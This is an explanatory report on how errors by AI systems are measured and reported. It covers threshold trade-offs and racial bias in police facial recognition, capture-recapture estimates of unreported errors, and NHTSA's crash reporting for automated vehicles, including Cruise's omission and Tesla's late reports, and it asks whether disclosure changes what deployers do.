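A police force can immediately reduce its false alerts by raising the system's similarity threshold. The National Physical Laboratory's 2026 test of the Corsight system shows how large the effect is. Researchers filmed 401 volunteers making about 4,000 walks past police cameras and compared their faces with a watchlist of 180,000 images. The volunteers were not on the watchlist, so any alert was false. In a separate run, the researchers added the volunteers' photographs to the watchlist to measure how often the system recognised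 them.

| Threshold | False alerts | Volunteers recognised when listed | False alert rate: Black | Asian | White |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 48 | 94% | 3.52% | 0.71% | 0.12% |
| 50 | 21 | 92% | 1.71% | 0.20% | 0% |
| 55 | 7 | 89% | 0.54% | 0.10% | 0% |
| 60 | 2 | 87% | 0.18% | 0% | 0% |
| 63 | 0 | 83% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The watchlist was about ten times the size of the Met's, so a force with 18,000 images should expect false alert rates about a tenth as high.

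Raising the threshold from lowest to highest removed all 48 false alerts but increased the share of listed people the system missed from 6% to 17%. A force that publishes only its false alerts gets credit for the improvement without disclosing the increase in missed people. Two forces using the same software can also report very different error counts because they chose different settings. The Met at least logs the threshold for every deployment, and in 2026 it was always 0.64. Corsight uses another scale, so its thresholds can't be compared with the Met's.

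Raising the threshold also limits what a test can show about race. The differences between ethnic and gender groups were statistically significant at 50 but not at 55, although at 55 the Black volunteers still had a false alert rate of 0.54% and the white volunteers had no false alerts. Only three people had triggered a false alert at that setting, which the laboratory says was too few to reveal any variation. A stricter threshold protects people because fewer of them are wrongly flagged, but a "not significant" result at such a threshold often means that there were too few errors to compare.

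The laboratory calls a system equitable if any significant difference between groups would be inconsequential for the people affected. Its main benchmark is police guidance that false alerts should affect fewer than one in 1,000 people in most situations. By that definition, a system can be equitable even if errors are several times more common in one group than another, as long as they are rare in every group.

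Mansfield's earlier test of the Met's own software shows the same pattern. At thresholds of 0.56 and 0.58, significantly more Black volunteers had false alerts than Asian or white volunteers. At 0.60, seven volunteers had false alerts and the imbalance was not significant. At 0.64, there were no false alerts, so Mansfield recorded a false-alert rate of zero for every group.

The test was too small for that zero to settle the argument about the Met's ten false alerts. At the Met's rate of 1 in 300,000, with allowance for the larger watchlist, about 4,000 walks would produce 0.13 false alerts on average. The test would therefore have found none about seven times out of eight, however unequal the underlying rates were. The imbalance at lower thresholds is more informative, and it is in the same direction as the one in the street record. The laboratory's test of the software that British police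 use for stored images also found a higher false positive rate for Black people (5.5%) than for white people (0.04%), according to DIGIT. A real difference in London therefore seems more likely than chance, though nobody yet knows how large it is.

Significance can also change from one study to the next. Essex Police (2026) described evaluations of its system by Cambridge and the National Physical Laboratory. Both found that it was best at recognising Black men, but only the Cambridge researchers considered the difference significant. A headline reporting either verdict alone would make the studies seem to disagree much more than they do.

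### Estimating the errors that nobody reported

All these intervals cover only chance variation. They are calculated as if someone had recorded every error, so they don't account for underreporting, the gap between the reportable errors that occur and those that deployers report. A count of ten with an interval from 5 to 18 could still come from a system that made 200 errors, if nobody recorded the other 190.

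One way to estimate the missing cases comes from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. Later she makes a second catch and checks how many are marked. If a third of the second catch is marked, she probably marked about a third of all the fish.

The same method, capture-recapture, works with two lists of errors. Let *n*₁ be the number of cases on the first list, *n*₂ the number on the second and *m* the number on both. The share of the second list that also appears on the first, *m*/*n*₂, is an estimate of the share of all cases that the first list caught, *n*₁/*N*. Setting the two equal gives the total:

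*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose a regulator has 20 reports of false matches, a group of defence lawyers knows of 15, and five cases are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. Together the lists contain 30 different cases, so about 30 more are on neither.

The estimate is rough when the overlap is small. One more shared case would lower it to 50, and one fewer would raise it to 75. A version of the formula that corrects for a tendency to overestimate in small samples gives 55, with an approximate 95% interval from 30 to a little over 80. Correct matching is therefore important. If the lawyers withhold a client's name and the regulator fails to notice that it already has the case, *m* falls and the estimate rises.

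The method also assumes that a case on one list is no more likely than any other case to be on the second. This is usually false for AI errors. Suppose there are 60 wrongful arrests and only 20 get press coverage. Two researchers each compile a list from news stories, and each finds 10 of the 20, with five cases in common. The formula gives 10 × 10 / 5, or 20. That is exactly the number of arrests that made the news, but it leaves out the 40 that did not. Whenever two lists tend to include the same cases, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

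Public catalogues of AI incidents that draw on news reports miss errors that no journalist heard about. The OECD's *London Police's AI Facial Recognition Leads to 173 Arrests, Sparks Privacy Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international monitor that classifies incidents from news articles, mentions one misidentification in 470,000 scans in Croydon. The AI Incident Database has an entry on racial differences in British police software that links to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025). Comparing the two catalogues would show how thoroughly each covers the press, but not how many errors went unreported.

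The formula would fail in the same way for the counts of American wrongful arrests. If seven of the *Washington Post*'s eight cases were among the ACLU's eleven from the same period, it would give a total of about 13, implying that almost every wrongful arrest had become public. It is much more likely that both organisations learned of cases from lawsuits and reporters.

The estimate can also be too high if people who complain to a regulator are then less likely to contact a lawyer, because the lists will overlap too little. With AI errors, though, serious and well-documented cases tend to reach every list, so the estimate is usually too low. It can still be useful as a minimum.

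The best second list comes from a random audit, because the auditor chooses files without knowing whether anyone has reported an error in them. If an audit of closed cases found 15 false matches and the police had reported five of them, a regulator could fairly conclude that about two thirds went unreported. This works only if the auditor can recognise a false match from the file.

### What medicine has learned about missing reports

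Medical regulators have collected reports of harm for decades, so researchers have had time to measure how many are missing. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that compared the number of drug side effects reported with a fuller estimate of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported, or about 16 for every one reported.

The figure does not apply directly to AI. Doctors often report side effects voluntarily, and they may not suspect the drug when a patient was already ill. A robotaxi operator with a legal duty to report has sensors that record collisions. But an employer whose software wrongly ranks an applicant low may be even less likely to notice the error than a doctor is to notice a side effect. The figure still shows that conscientious professionals can fail to report most side effects, even with an established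 reporting system and no wish to hide anything. A regulator that receives few reports about an AI system should therefore not assume that few errors occurred.

AI medical devices provide more direct evidence. Manufacturers must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions connected with their products. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen, Stern and colleagues, 2025) analysed the FDA's adverse event reports for devices that use AI and found that nearly all of them concerned a handful of devices.

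Those few devices could be unusually dangerous, but they could also be the most widely used, have faults that users notice easily, or come from manufacturers that report every minor problem. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations without exposure figures, such as the number of patients or scans. Crash reports have the same limitation when they omit the miles driven.

The lack of reports for the other devices is also hard to interpret. A user can see when a device breaks, but when software overlooks a tumour on a scan, the doctor may overlook it too, and by the time someone diagnoses the cancer, it may not occur to anyone to check what the software displayed. Ranking the devices by number of reports and recommending those with the fewest would therefore be a mistake.

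### When a rise in reports is good news

If only 6% of errors reach a regulator, small improvements in reporting can affect the published count more than any change in safety. Suppose a type of system causes 1,000 errors a year, and deployers report 60 of them. The regulator then sends out a simpler form and starts checking who has filed. The next year deployers report 18% of their errors, but they have also learned from the earlier reports and cut the number of errors to 500. The published count rises by 50%, from 60 to 90, even though the number of errors has halved.

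Reports can also fall while errors rise. If errors doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 while the reporting rate fell from 6% to 2%, reports would drop from 60 to 40, and a minister could wrongly announce an improvement. A rise or fall in reports says little about the number of errors until someone has estimated the reporting rate in both years, by audit or by comparing independent lists.

A regulator without such an estimate can compare the change in reports of minor errors with the change in reports of grave ones. Deaths and long wrongful detentions are hard to overlook, so their reporting rate should change less than the rate for minor errors. If minor reports triple while grave ones stay level, better reporting is the more likely explanation. If both rise faster than exposure, the system is probably becoming more dangerous. This comparison is unreliable when there are few grave cases, as in most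 AI reporting schemes. An increase from two grave cases one year to four the next could easily be due to chance.

Timing can also help distinguish a rise in errors from a rise in reporting. An increase that starts in the same month as a new form, a fine or a well-publicised lawsuit probably has a lot to do with reporting. An increase that follows a software update, and appears only among deployers who installed it, is much more worrying. To see that pattern, the regulator needs each report to give the software version, the date of the error and the date of filing. It also needs to know which deployers had the update but reported nothing.

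## How a regulator acts on crash reports from automated vehicles

Since 2021, carmakers and robotaxi operators in the United States have had to report crashes involving automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency. NHTSA introduced this requirement in its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). Each report includes the time of the crash and the version of the driving software. The agency can investigate the company and order a recall. Before the order, NHTSA had few timely sources of crash news, and the information it received varied from company to company, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023).

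### What companies have to report

The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names in it. In May 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Car owners have no duty to report.

The companies must report crashes involving two kinds of software. An automated driving system, such as the software in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 system steers and controls the speed, but a human driver must supervise it the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and so is the system it sells to drivers as Full Self-Driving (FSD).

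A crash counts if the software was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before it began until it ended. The reporting deadline depends on how severe the crash was. The table gives the rules in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, air bag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
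| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| No crash | No report | No report |

The company does not have to decide whether its software was to blame. Tesla must report a crash even if it attributes the crash to the driver, whereas police in Jacksonville could attribute a wrongful arrest to eyewitnesses and record no facial recognition error. The reporting period begins when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story, even if it has not verified the account. The drawback is that the database includes many crashes that the software did not cause, such as when another driver hits a robotaxi from behind.

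The form covers the vehicle, the road, the speed before the crash, the injuries, how the company learned of the crash and what data it holds, and it ends with a written narrative. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What the public can read

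NHTSA posts the reports online every month without personal details. Companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions its system was designed for, and the narrative. They are supposed to mark only the sensitive words in the narrative.

Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports and withholds nearly everything it can from the public. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that the company had redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted almost none. NHTSA receives the full text, so the redactions do not hinder its investigators, but researchers and rival engineers cannot learn from the crashes. Lambert has been identifying the fatal crashes in the reports by matching the city, time and vehicle to local news stories, a slow way to recover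 details the narratives would have provided.

NHTSA's chief counsel can reject a claim of confidentiality, and in May 2026 the agency said it would keep reviewing what companies marked as confidential. In a letter the next month, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked why NHTSA had let Tesla redact so much (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

### The changes of June 2025

Some people had expected the new Trump administration to repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. NHTSA kept the order but reduced its reporting requirements. A Level 2 crash is no longer reportable merely because someone towed a car away. The agency also dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes, many reports of minor damage, duplicate reports from several companies, and scheduled updates with no new information.

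NHTSA also stopped requiring companies to file a report for months in which they had no crashes. It can do without these reports more easily than Virginia could, because it knows which companies must report and looks for unreported crashes in police reports, complaints and the press.

NHTSA argued that it should spend its time on the reports most likely to reveal a defect, and that "fender bender" reports rarely did. It estimates that the changes cut the industry's paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208, the work of about ten full-time employees spread across 106 companies. In *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*, Consumer Reports welcomed the decision to keep the order but objected that the new version dropped some useful reporting and did little about companies that underreport.

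NHTSA invited comments again in 2026, when it needed to renew its permission to collect the data. It received fourteen, including one from Consumer Reports (2026). Most commenters supported the order but wanted changes, and NHTSA made none. It said that reports of near misses would add to the burden and that independent verification would delay reports meant to arrive while the evidence is fresh. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

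Crash counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable, because the narrower definition would reduce the count even if the roads were no safer. Lambert found that Tesla's monthly reports keep reaching new highs. The narrower definition cannot explain that increase, which must have another cause, such as more driving with the software, more crashes per mile or better reporting.

### From a report to a software change

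NHTSA expects about 9,100 new crash reports a year. Staff screen them for patterns, along with owner complaints and news coverage. If several crashes look alike, the agency's Office of Defects Investigation can open a preliminary evaluation and send the company an information request, a list of questions it must answer. The office may then study the suspected defect in more detail in an engineering analysis. A successful case usually ends in a recall, which for software often means an over-the-air update.

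NHTSA's *PE24031 Open Resume*, from its investigation of Tesla's FSD, lists four reported crashes, one of them fatal, in which cars using FSD had entered areas of poor visibility. The conditions included sun glare, fog and airborne dust, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01*. FSD relies on cameras, and the investigators wanted to know whether it could detect when visibility had become too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The investigation's dates, which show how long a regulator can take to act on crash reports, are in NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

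| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports it to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation covering 2.4 million cars |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA moves to an engineering analysis, having identified nine crashes |

The longest avoidable delay was probably the seven months Tesla took to send the crash report. NHTSA acted on it less than four months later. Tesla began work on a fix the day after filing, which suggests that having to report the crash may have prompted the work, although one internal review could have led to both the report and the fix.

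Tesla analyzed the nine crashes and concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of them. In March 2026, more than two years after the fatal crash, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. NHTSA next plans to test whether the system warns drivers early enough for them to respond (*EA26002 Open Resume*, 2026).

Some investigations end with a software change but no recall. In April 2026, NHTSA closed its inquiry into a feature that lets owners move a parked Tesla by phone, after Tesla had issued six updates, according to NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla’s Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk* (2026).

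### What prompts a recall

Mandatory reports did not prompt the investigation that led to Tesla's recall of two million cars with Autopilot. NHTSA opened it on 13 August 2021, one day after companies could first file reports through the order's online portal. The agency already knew of a series of crashes in which Teslas had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. According to Teslarati, the December 2023 recall added more prominent warnings and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another to check whether the recall had worked.

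Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, has issued recalls both with and without prior reports under NHTSA's crash-reporting order. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents, including collisions with gates, chains and parked cars, some of which Waymo had reported under the order. Waymo updated its software that year and filed a recall of about 1,200 vehicles in May 2025. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation after a media report that a Waymo had driven past a stopped school bus. No crash had occurred, so Waymo had nothing to report under the order. It recalled about 3,000 vehicles that December.

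The agency's case files list where it learned of the incidents, and they show how much depends on whether anything was hit:

| Investigation | Complaints and petitions | Mandatory reports or media | Manufacturer | Incidents that were crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FSD in poor visibility | 0 | 7 | 2 | 9 of 9 |
| FSD breaking traffic laws | 44 | 14 | 0 | 14 of 58 |
| Tesla robotaxis speeding in school zones | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

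Owners reported none of the crashes in poor visibility, so without mandatory reports NHTSA might have taken much longer to see the pattern. In the other two cases, the agency relied on information from the public. NHTSA's *PE25012 Open Resume* concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road, and 41 of the 44 complaints described incidents without a crash. In the school-zone case, opened in October 2026, a petitioner sent the agency links to three videos, according to NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026).

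The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, has also complained of a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars getting in the way of emergency crews (Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026)). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance could contribute to a death without being in a crash. The senators want companies to report such incidents, along with traffic violations and sudden stops. NHTSA is instead drafting standards for how automated vehicles should behave and aims to finish them before the end of Trump's term, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Standards could prevent some of these failures, but the agency would still need a way to learn about the others.

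### What Cruise left out

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of an empty robotaxi. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with severe injuries.

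Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, as the order then required, but did not mention the dragging. Its follow-up report ten days after the crash also left it out. More than 100 Cruise employees knew of the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired. Staff had planned to play a video of the crash without explaining it, but poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody described what it was supposed to show.

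California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, said the footage it saw that day ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a human driver, citing the risk to the public and the company's misrepresentation of the crash.

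Regulators who had only the written reports would have formed a false view of what happened. The omission was discovered because two agencies compared information and there was a video. Few police searches leave evidence as clear as that video, and a regulator that relied on the deployer's account would have had no reason to ask for more.

The correction to the software was quick once the facts were known. In November 2023 Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed how they responded after a collision. The penalties took longer:

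| Authority | Outcome | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Settlement, June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | Consent order, September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | Deferred prosecution agreement, November 2024 | $500,000 |

In its agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise admitted to filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, a tiny fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors spent on the company.

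Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the federal fine did. Within days, the company stopped driverless service across the country. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. Cruise later resumed some driving with humans behind the wheel, but its business never recovered. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024, citing cost and growing competition, so the crash was not the only reason. Still, a company that considers leaving an embarrassing fact out of a report today has much more to fear from a state that can take its cars off the road than from the federal fine.

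### Tesla's late reports

Every report under the order includes the date of the crash, so NHTSA can see how long a company took to file. In August 2025, it opened an audit of Tesla after noticing that many of the company's reports described crashes from several months earlier or more. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 of these reports. Most had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning about the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

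That explanation could be a defence, because the deadline runs from when Tesla received notice of a crash, not from the crash itself. If a faulty component stopped a car from sending its data, nobody at the company may have known there was anything to report. The agency therefore asked when Tesla had first heard of each crash and requested a history of system outages since 2021.

Late reports can hold up defect investigations too. One of the 123 is also among the reports that NHTSA cites in the poor-visibility case.

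The audit was also meant to find crashes that Tesla had never reported. In September 2025, NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) told Tesla to list every reportable crash it had learned of from customers since August 2021 but not reported. Two weeks later, NHTSA revised the letter and dropped that demand. It instead asked how Tesla handled complaints that its own data did not corroborate, and why it had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had read about in *The Independent*. The new questions were easier for Tesla to answer and probably less likely to reveal how many crashes were missing. The order requires companies to report allegations whether or not they seem credible, so a company would violate it by waiting for the car's data to confirm a complaint.

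Tesla began to respond on 21 November. Its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asks NHTSA to keep the marked material secret "in perpetuity", partly because disclosure would show competitors how the company finds and investigates incidents. Some of the material may deserve protection, but if it stays secret, the public cannot see why the largest source of Level 2 reports filed them late, or judge whether the problem has gone away.

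The audit has led to no known finding or penalty. The closest thing to a result came in the poor-visibility case in March 2026, when NHTSA said that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to underreporting of crashes during part of the period it examined. If each of the 123 reports were a separate violation, an average delay of 41 days would be enough for the possible fine to reach the $139 million ceiling.

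### Crash rates without a mileage field

The order does not collect the number of miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from its reports alone. Tesla's large share of Level 2 reports is therefore ambiguous, like the FDA's reports on AI medical devices. It could reflect a higher crash rate, more miles driven, or connected cars that detect more crashes than other makes do. Lambert, who is critical of the company, accepts that Tesla probably has the most miles. NHTSA also says on its data page that some companies reported Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, and vice versa.

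NHTSA told commenters who wanted mileage reported that the order is an early-warning system and was never meant for comparing companies. It can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This is reasonable if the aim is to find defects, since four similar crashes in fog deserve attention however many miles the vehicles have driven. The argument is weaker when companies market their products with crash rates that the regulator cannot check. Reporting mileage need not add much work, either. Under a consent order, NHTSA required Cruise to report its total miles and the number of vehicles it operated.

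Tesla's published figures show what can go wrong. Its executives have called FSD ten times safer than a human driver. The senators' letter, which draws on a Reuters investigation, lists several problems with the company's comparison:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which air bags deployed but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed, a broader group that includes many milder ones.
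- It compared its cars with all vehicles on American roads, which are older on average and have fewer safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact. If a driver saw trouble coming and took over ten seconds beforehand, NHTSA's order would include the crash and Tesla's rate would not.
- It relied on data sent by the cars, which may not arrive if the crash destroys the equipment that sends it.

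All four choices would tend to make FSD look safer. NHTSA's 30-second window can make it look less safe by including crashes that the driver alone caused after switching the system off.

Waymo's rates are more credible because the company publishes its mileage and takes its crash counts from the reports it must file with NHTSA. Outsiders can check the crashes but have to trust Waymo on the mileage. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles in four cities with estimated rates for human drivers in the same places. They found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%. By September 2025, Waymo had driven 127 million miles and put the reduction at 91%.

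Insurance claims provide a check independent of crash reports. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims from 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo vehicles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than expected for human drivers. Claims also have delays and gaps, but people file them to get paid, and Waymo does not decide whether they file.

Critics point out that Waymo helped to produce both studies. The journalist David Zipper argued in Bloomberg in January 2026 that nobody yet knew whether robotaxis were safer than human drivers. The human figures also include drunk drivers and old cars, so the results do not show that a Waymo is safer than a sober driver in a new car with automatic braking. For less serious injuries, Kusano and colleagues raised the human crash rate to account for crashes that people don't report to the police. Some adjustment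 is needed because robotaxi companies report nearly every crash, but it makes the size of Waymo's advantage depend partly on an estimate.

The evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries than average drivers is fairly strong, since crash reports and insurance claims both show this and the differences are large. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average driver would average about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles and would have roughly a one in five chance of having none.

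## Whether disclosure changes what deployers do

NHTSA can order a recall, so a carmaker has a reason to fix its software even if nobody outside the agency reads its crash reports. Most bodies that receive reports about police or hiring software have no comparable power, so those reports can change what deployers do only by some other means.

### Four ways a report could work

Public embarrassment changes what a deployer does only if readers notice a bad figure and the deployer cares what they think. Pressure from buyers or overseers works only if they can withhold money or permission, as a council can when deciding whether to renew a contract. Legal liability requires a victim who learns of the error and a court willing to award damages or order a change. The deployer may also find errors while compiling its reports and correct their causes, even if no one else reads the reports.

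Learning aside, the deployer's incentive is easy to write down. Let *p* be the chance that an error reaches someone who can make the deployer pay for it, *L* the loss the deployer then suffers, and *c* the cost of preventing the error. Prevention pays if

*p* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a wrongful arrest costs a city $300,000 if the victim sues, and one victim in ten does. Each wrongful arrest then costs the city $30,000 on average, so a precaution that costs $50,000 for every arrest it prevents would lose money. If every victim sued, the same precaution would save money. Disclosure works mainly by raising the share of victims who sue. A deployer can respond by preventing errors, but it can also reduce that share by keeping poorer records, which is often cheaper.

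### Detroit's weekly reports

Detroit's police bought facial recognition software in 2017 and used it for nearly two years without a policy, according to BridgeDetroit, a local news site. In 2019 the Board of Police Commissioners, the civilian body that oversees the department, approved one. It limited searches to violent crimes and home invasions, barred arrests based solely on a match, and required the police to send the board a weekly report.

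The Detroit Police Department was still issuing the reports six years later. Its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) for the week ending 21 December 2025 lists one search, for a robbery, which produced no lead. It was the ninth search of the year. All nine probe images showed Black men, one of the nine searches produced a lead, and none broke the department's policy. The report gives the type of crime and the source of each image, but not whether a lead pointed to the right person.

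Wrongful arrests continued after the policy began. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams over a theft from a watch shop. The state police had searched for the thief's face. An expired driving licence photo of Williams was only the ninth-best match, according to expert testimony reported in Royal Examiner's *Facial Recognition in Policing is Getting State-by-State Guardrails*. Detectives put the licence photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had not been in the shop. The contractor picked Williams, who spent 30 hours in custody. In February 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours. She was eight months pregnant, and no description of the carjacker had mentioned a pregnancy.

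In a statement quoted in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the department said that only general policies guided its officers when they arrested Williams, and that it wrote a facial recognition policy "following the incident". That is hard to reconcile with the board's approval of a policy in 2019, unless "the incident" meant the search rather than the arrest.

Woodruff's case would have appeared in Detroit's reports, as in Maryland's, only as one search and one lead. David Martin, a professor at Wayne State University, read some of the Detroit reports for BridgeDetroit's *What we know so far about Detroit's controversial use of facial recognition*. He saw "pretty judicious use" because the number of searches equaled about 1% of the number of violent crimes in the city. That was a reasonable conclusion, but only about how often police used the software.

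### The Williams settlement

Williams sued in 2021. Three years later the city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit*. The city also agreed to new rules that a federal court can enforce until June 2028. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) reproduces the rules in full.

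The most important rule restricts the use of line-ups. Under the old policy, detectives could show a witness a facial recognition match and treat the witness's choice as the extra evidence they needed. Now a match and a line-up together are not enough for an arrest. Before any photo line-up, a supervisor must confirm that there is independent evidence against the suspect. The witness must have seen the culprit in person, which would have excluded the contractor who picked out Williams. The officer running the line-up must not know which photograph shows the suspect.

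Two examiners and a supervisor have to approve each lead, and two commanders have to approve any resulting arrest in writing. Detectives must attach the lead report to every warrant request so that the judge knows how they found the suspect. The report has to list flaws in the probe image and give the number of other photographs of the same person in the database. This number is useful because if the database contains five pictures of a man and the software picked out only the oldest, the other four are evidence against the match.

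The department's use of the software then fell sharply:

| Year | Searches | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 115 | 60% produced a possible match |
| 2023 | About 100 | Not published with the total |
| 2024 | 28 | Not published with the total |
| 2025 | 9 | One lead |

The 2023 figure is calculated from the department's statement to BridgeDetroit that use fell 91% between 2023 and 2025. The number of searches hardly changed over the three years when the weekly reports were the main outside check. The department credits the stricter rules for the later drop.

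The settlement may not explain all of the decline in 2024. MIRS reports that Detroit had already changed its line-up and facial recognition policies after Woodruff's arrest, so some of the decline may have come before the settlement took effect. Without a comparison city, other explanations also remain possible, such as a fall in the crimes that qualify for a search. Still, the likely causes on the police side all stem from wrongful arrests and the lawsuits over them. Nothing suggests that the board demanded a change because of something it saw in a weekly report.

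It is also unclear whether the remaining searches are more accurate. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often facial recognition has led to an arrest or a conviction. With more people reviewing each match, examiners may be rejecting wrong candidates who would once have become suspects, but they may also be rejecting some of the right ones. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the ACLU, welcomed the decline but noted that local forces can still ask the state police to run a search. The state police billed BridgeDetroit $1,000 when it asked for the number of such requests. Detroit says its reports to the board include its requests to the state police.

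The settlement also ordered an audit that could have supplied information missing from the weekly reports. The department's own civil rights division had 180 days to examine every case from February 2017 to August 2023 in which a facial recognition lead preceded an arrest or a warrant. For each case, it had to determine whether independent evidence supported the arrest, and alert prosecutors if the only support was the match and a line-up. The audit would not identify every false match, since police can have other evidence against the wrong person, but it would find the arrests most likely to be based on one.

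In spring 2026 the police confirmed that they had finished the audit but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings. The settlement does not require them to publish a summary. Their new annual report to the board must mention "any relevant lawsuits or settlements", so a wrongful arrest is guaranteed to appear in it only if the victim sues.

Legal liability, backed by a court order, is therefore the best explanation for the change in Detroit. The payment was small compared with the $2.4 million the department says it spent on the software. The order mattered more because it changed what detectives must do before an arrest and barred the city from weakening those rules for four years. The weekly reports' only use was to let outsiders check the 91% drop rather than take the department's word for it.

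### Britain's higher threshold

British police, unlike Detroit's, had an independent measurement of how often their facial recognition software made errors. They use the software to search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photographs. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches each month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). All forces use the same algorithm, supplied by Cognitec, so a change to one national setting affects every force.

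The Home Office, the interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test that algorithm, and police chiefs learned the results in September 2024. The system was more likely to suggest the wrong person when the probe image showed a woman, a Black person or anyone aged 40 or under. DIGIT reports that the false positive rate for Asian people was 4.0%, a hundred times the rate for white people.

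The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, responded by raising the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later. At the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%, and forces complained that "a once effective tactic" had become much less useful. Wilding and Boffey used the council's own documents to reveal the reversal in December 2025, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

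At 25,000 searches a month, that is a drop from about 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500. Nobody has published how many of the 10,500 lost results would have pointed to the right person, so it is unclear whether the stricter setting mainly left thousands of suspects unidentified or mainly kept police from spending time on innocent people. The forces could have settled this by recording which of their earlier leads proved right, but they argued for returning to the earlier setting based only on the number of leads.

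The police had a reasonable case for the lower threshold. A trained operator and an investigator are both supposed to check each result before anyone acts on it. If those checks work, a wrong suggestion wastes an officer's time, while a missed match could leave a rapist free. According to the council's documents, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but that is weak evidence if nobody was systematically looking for them.

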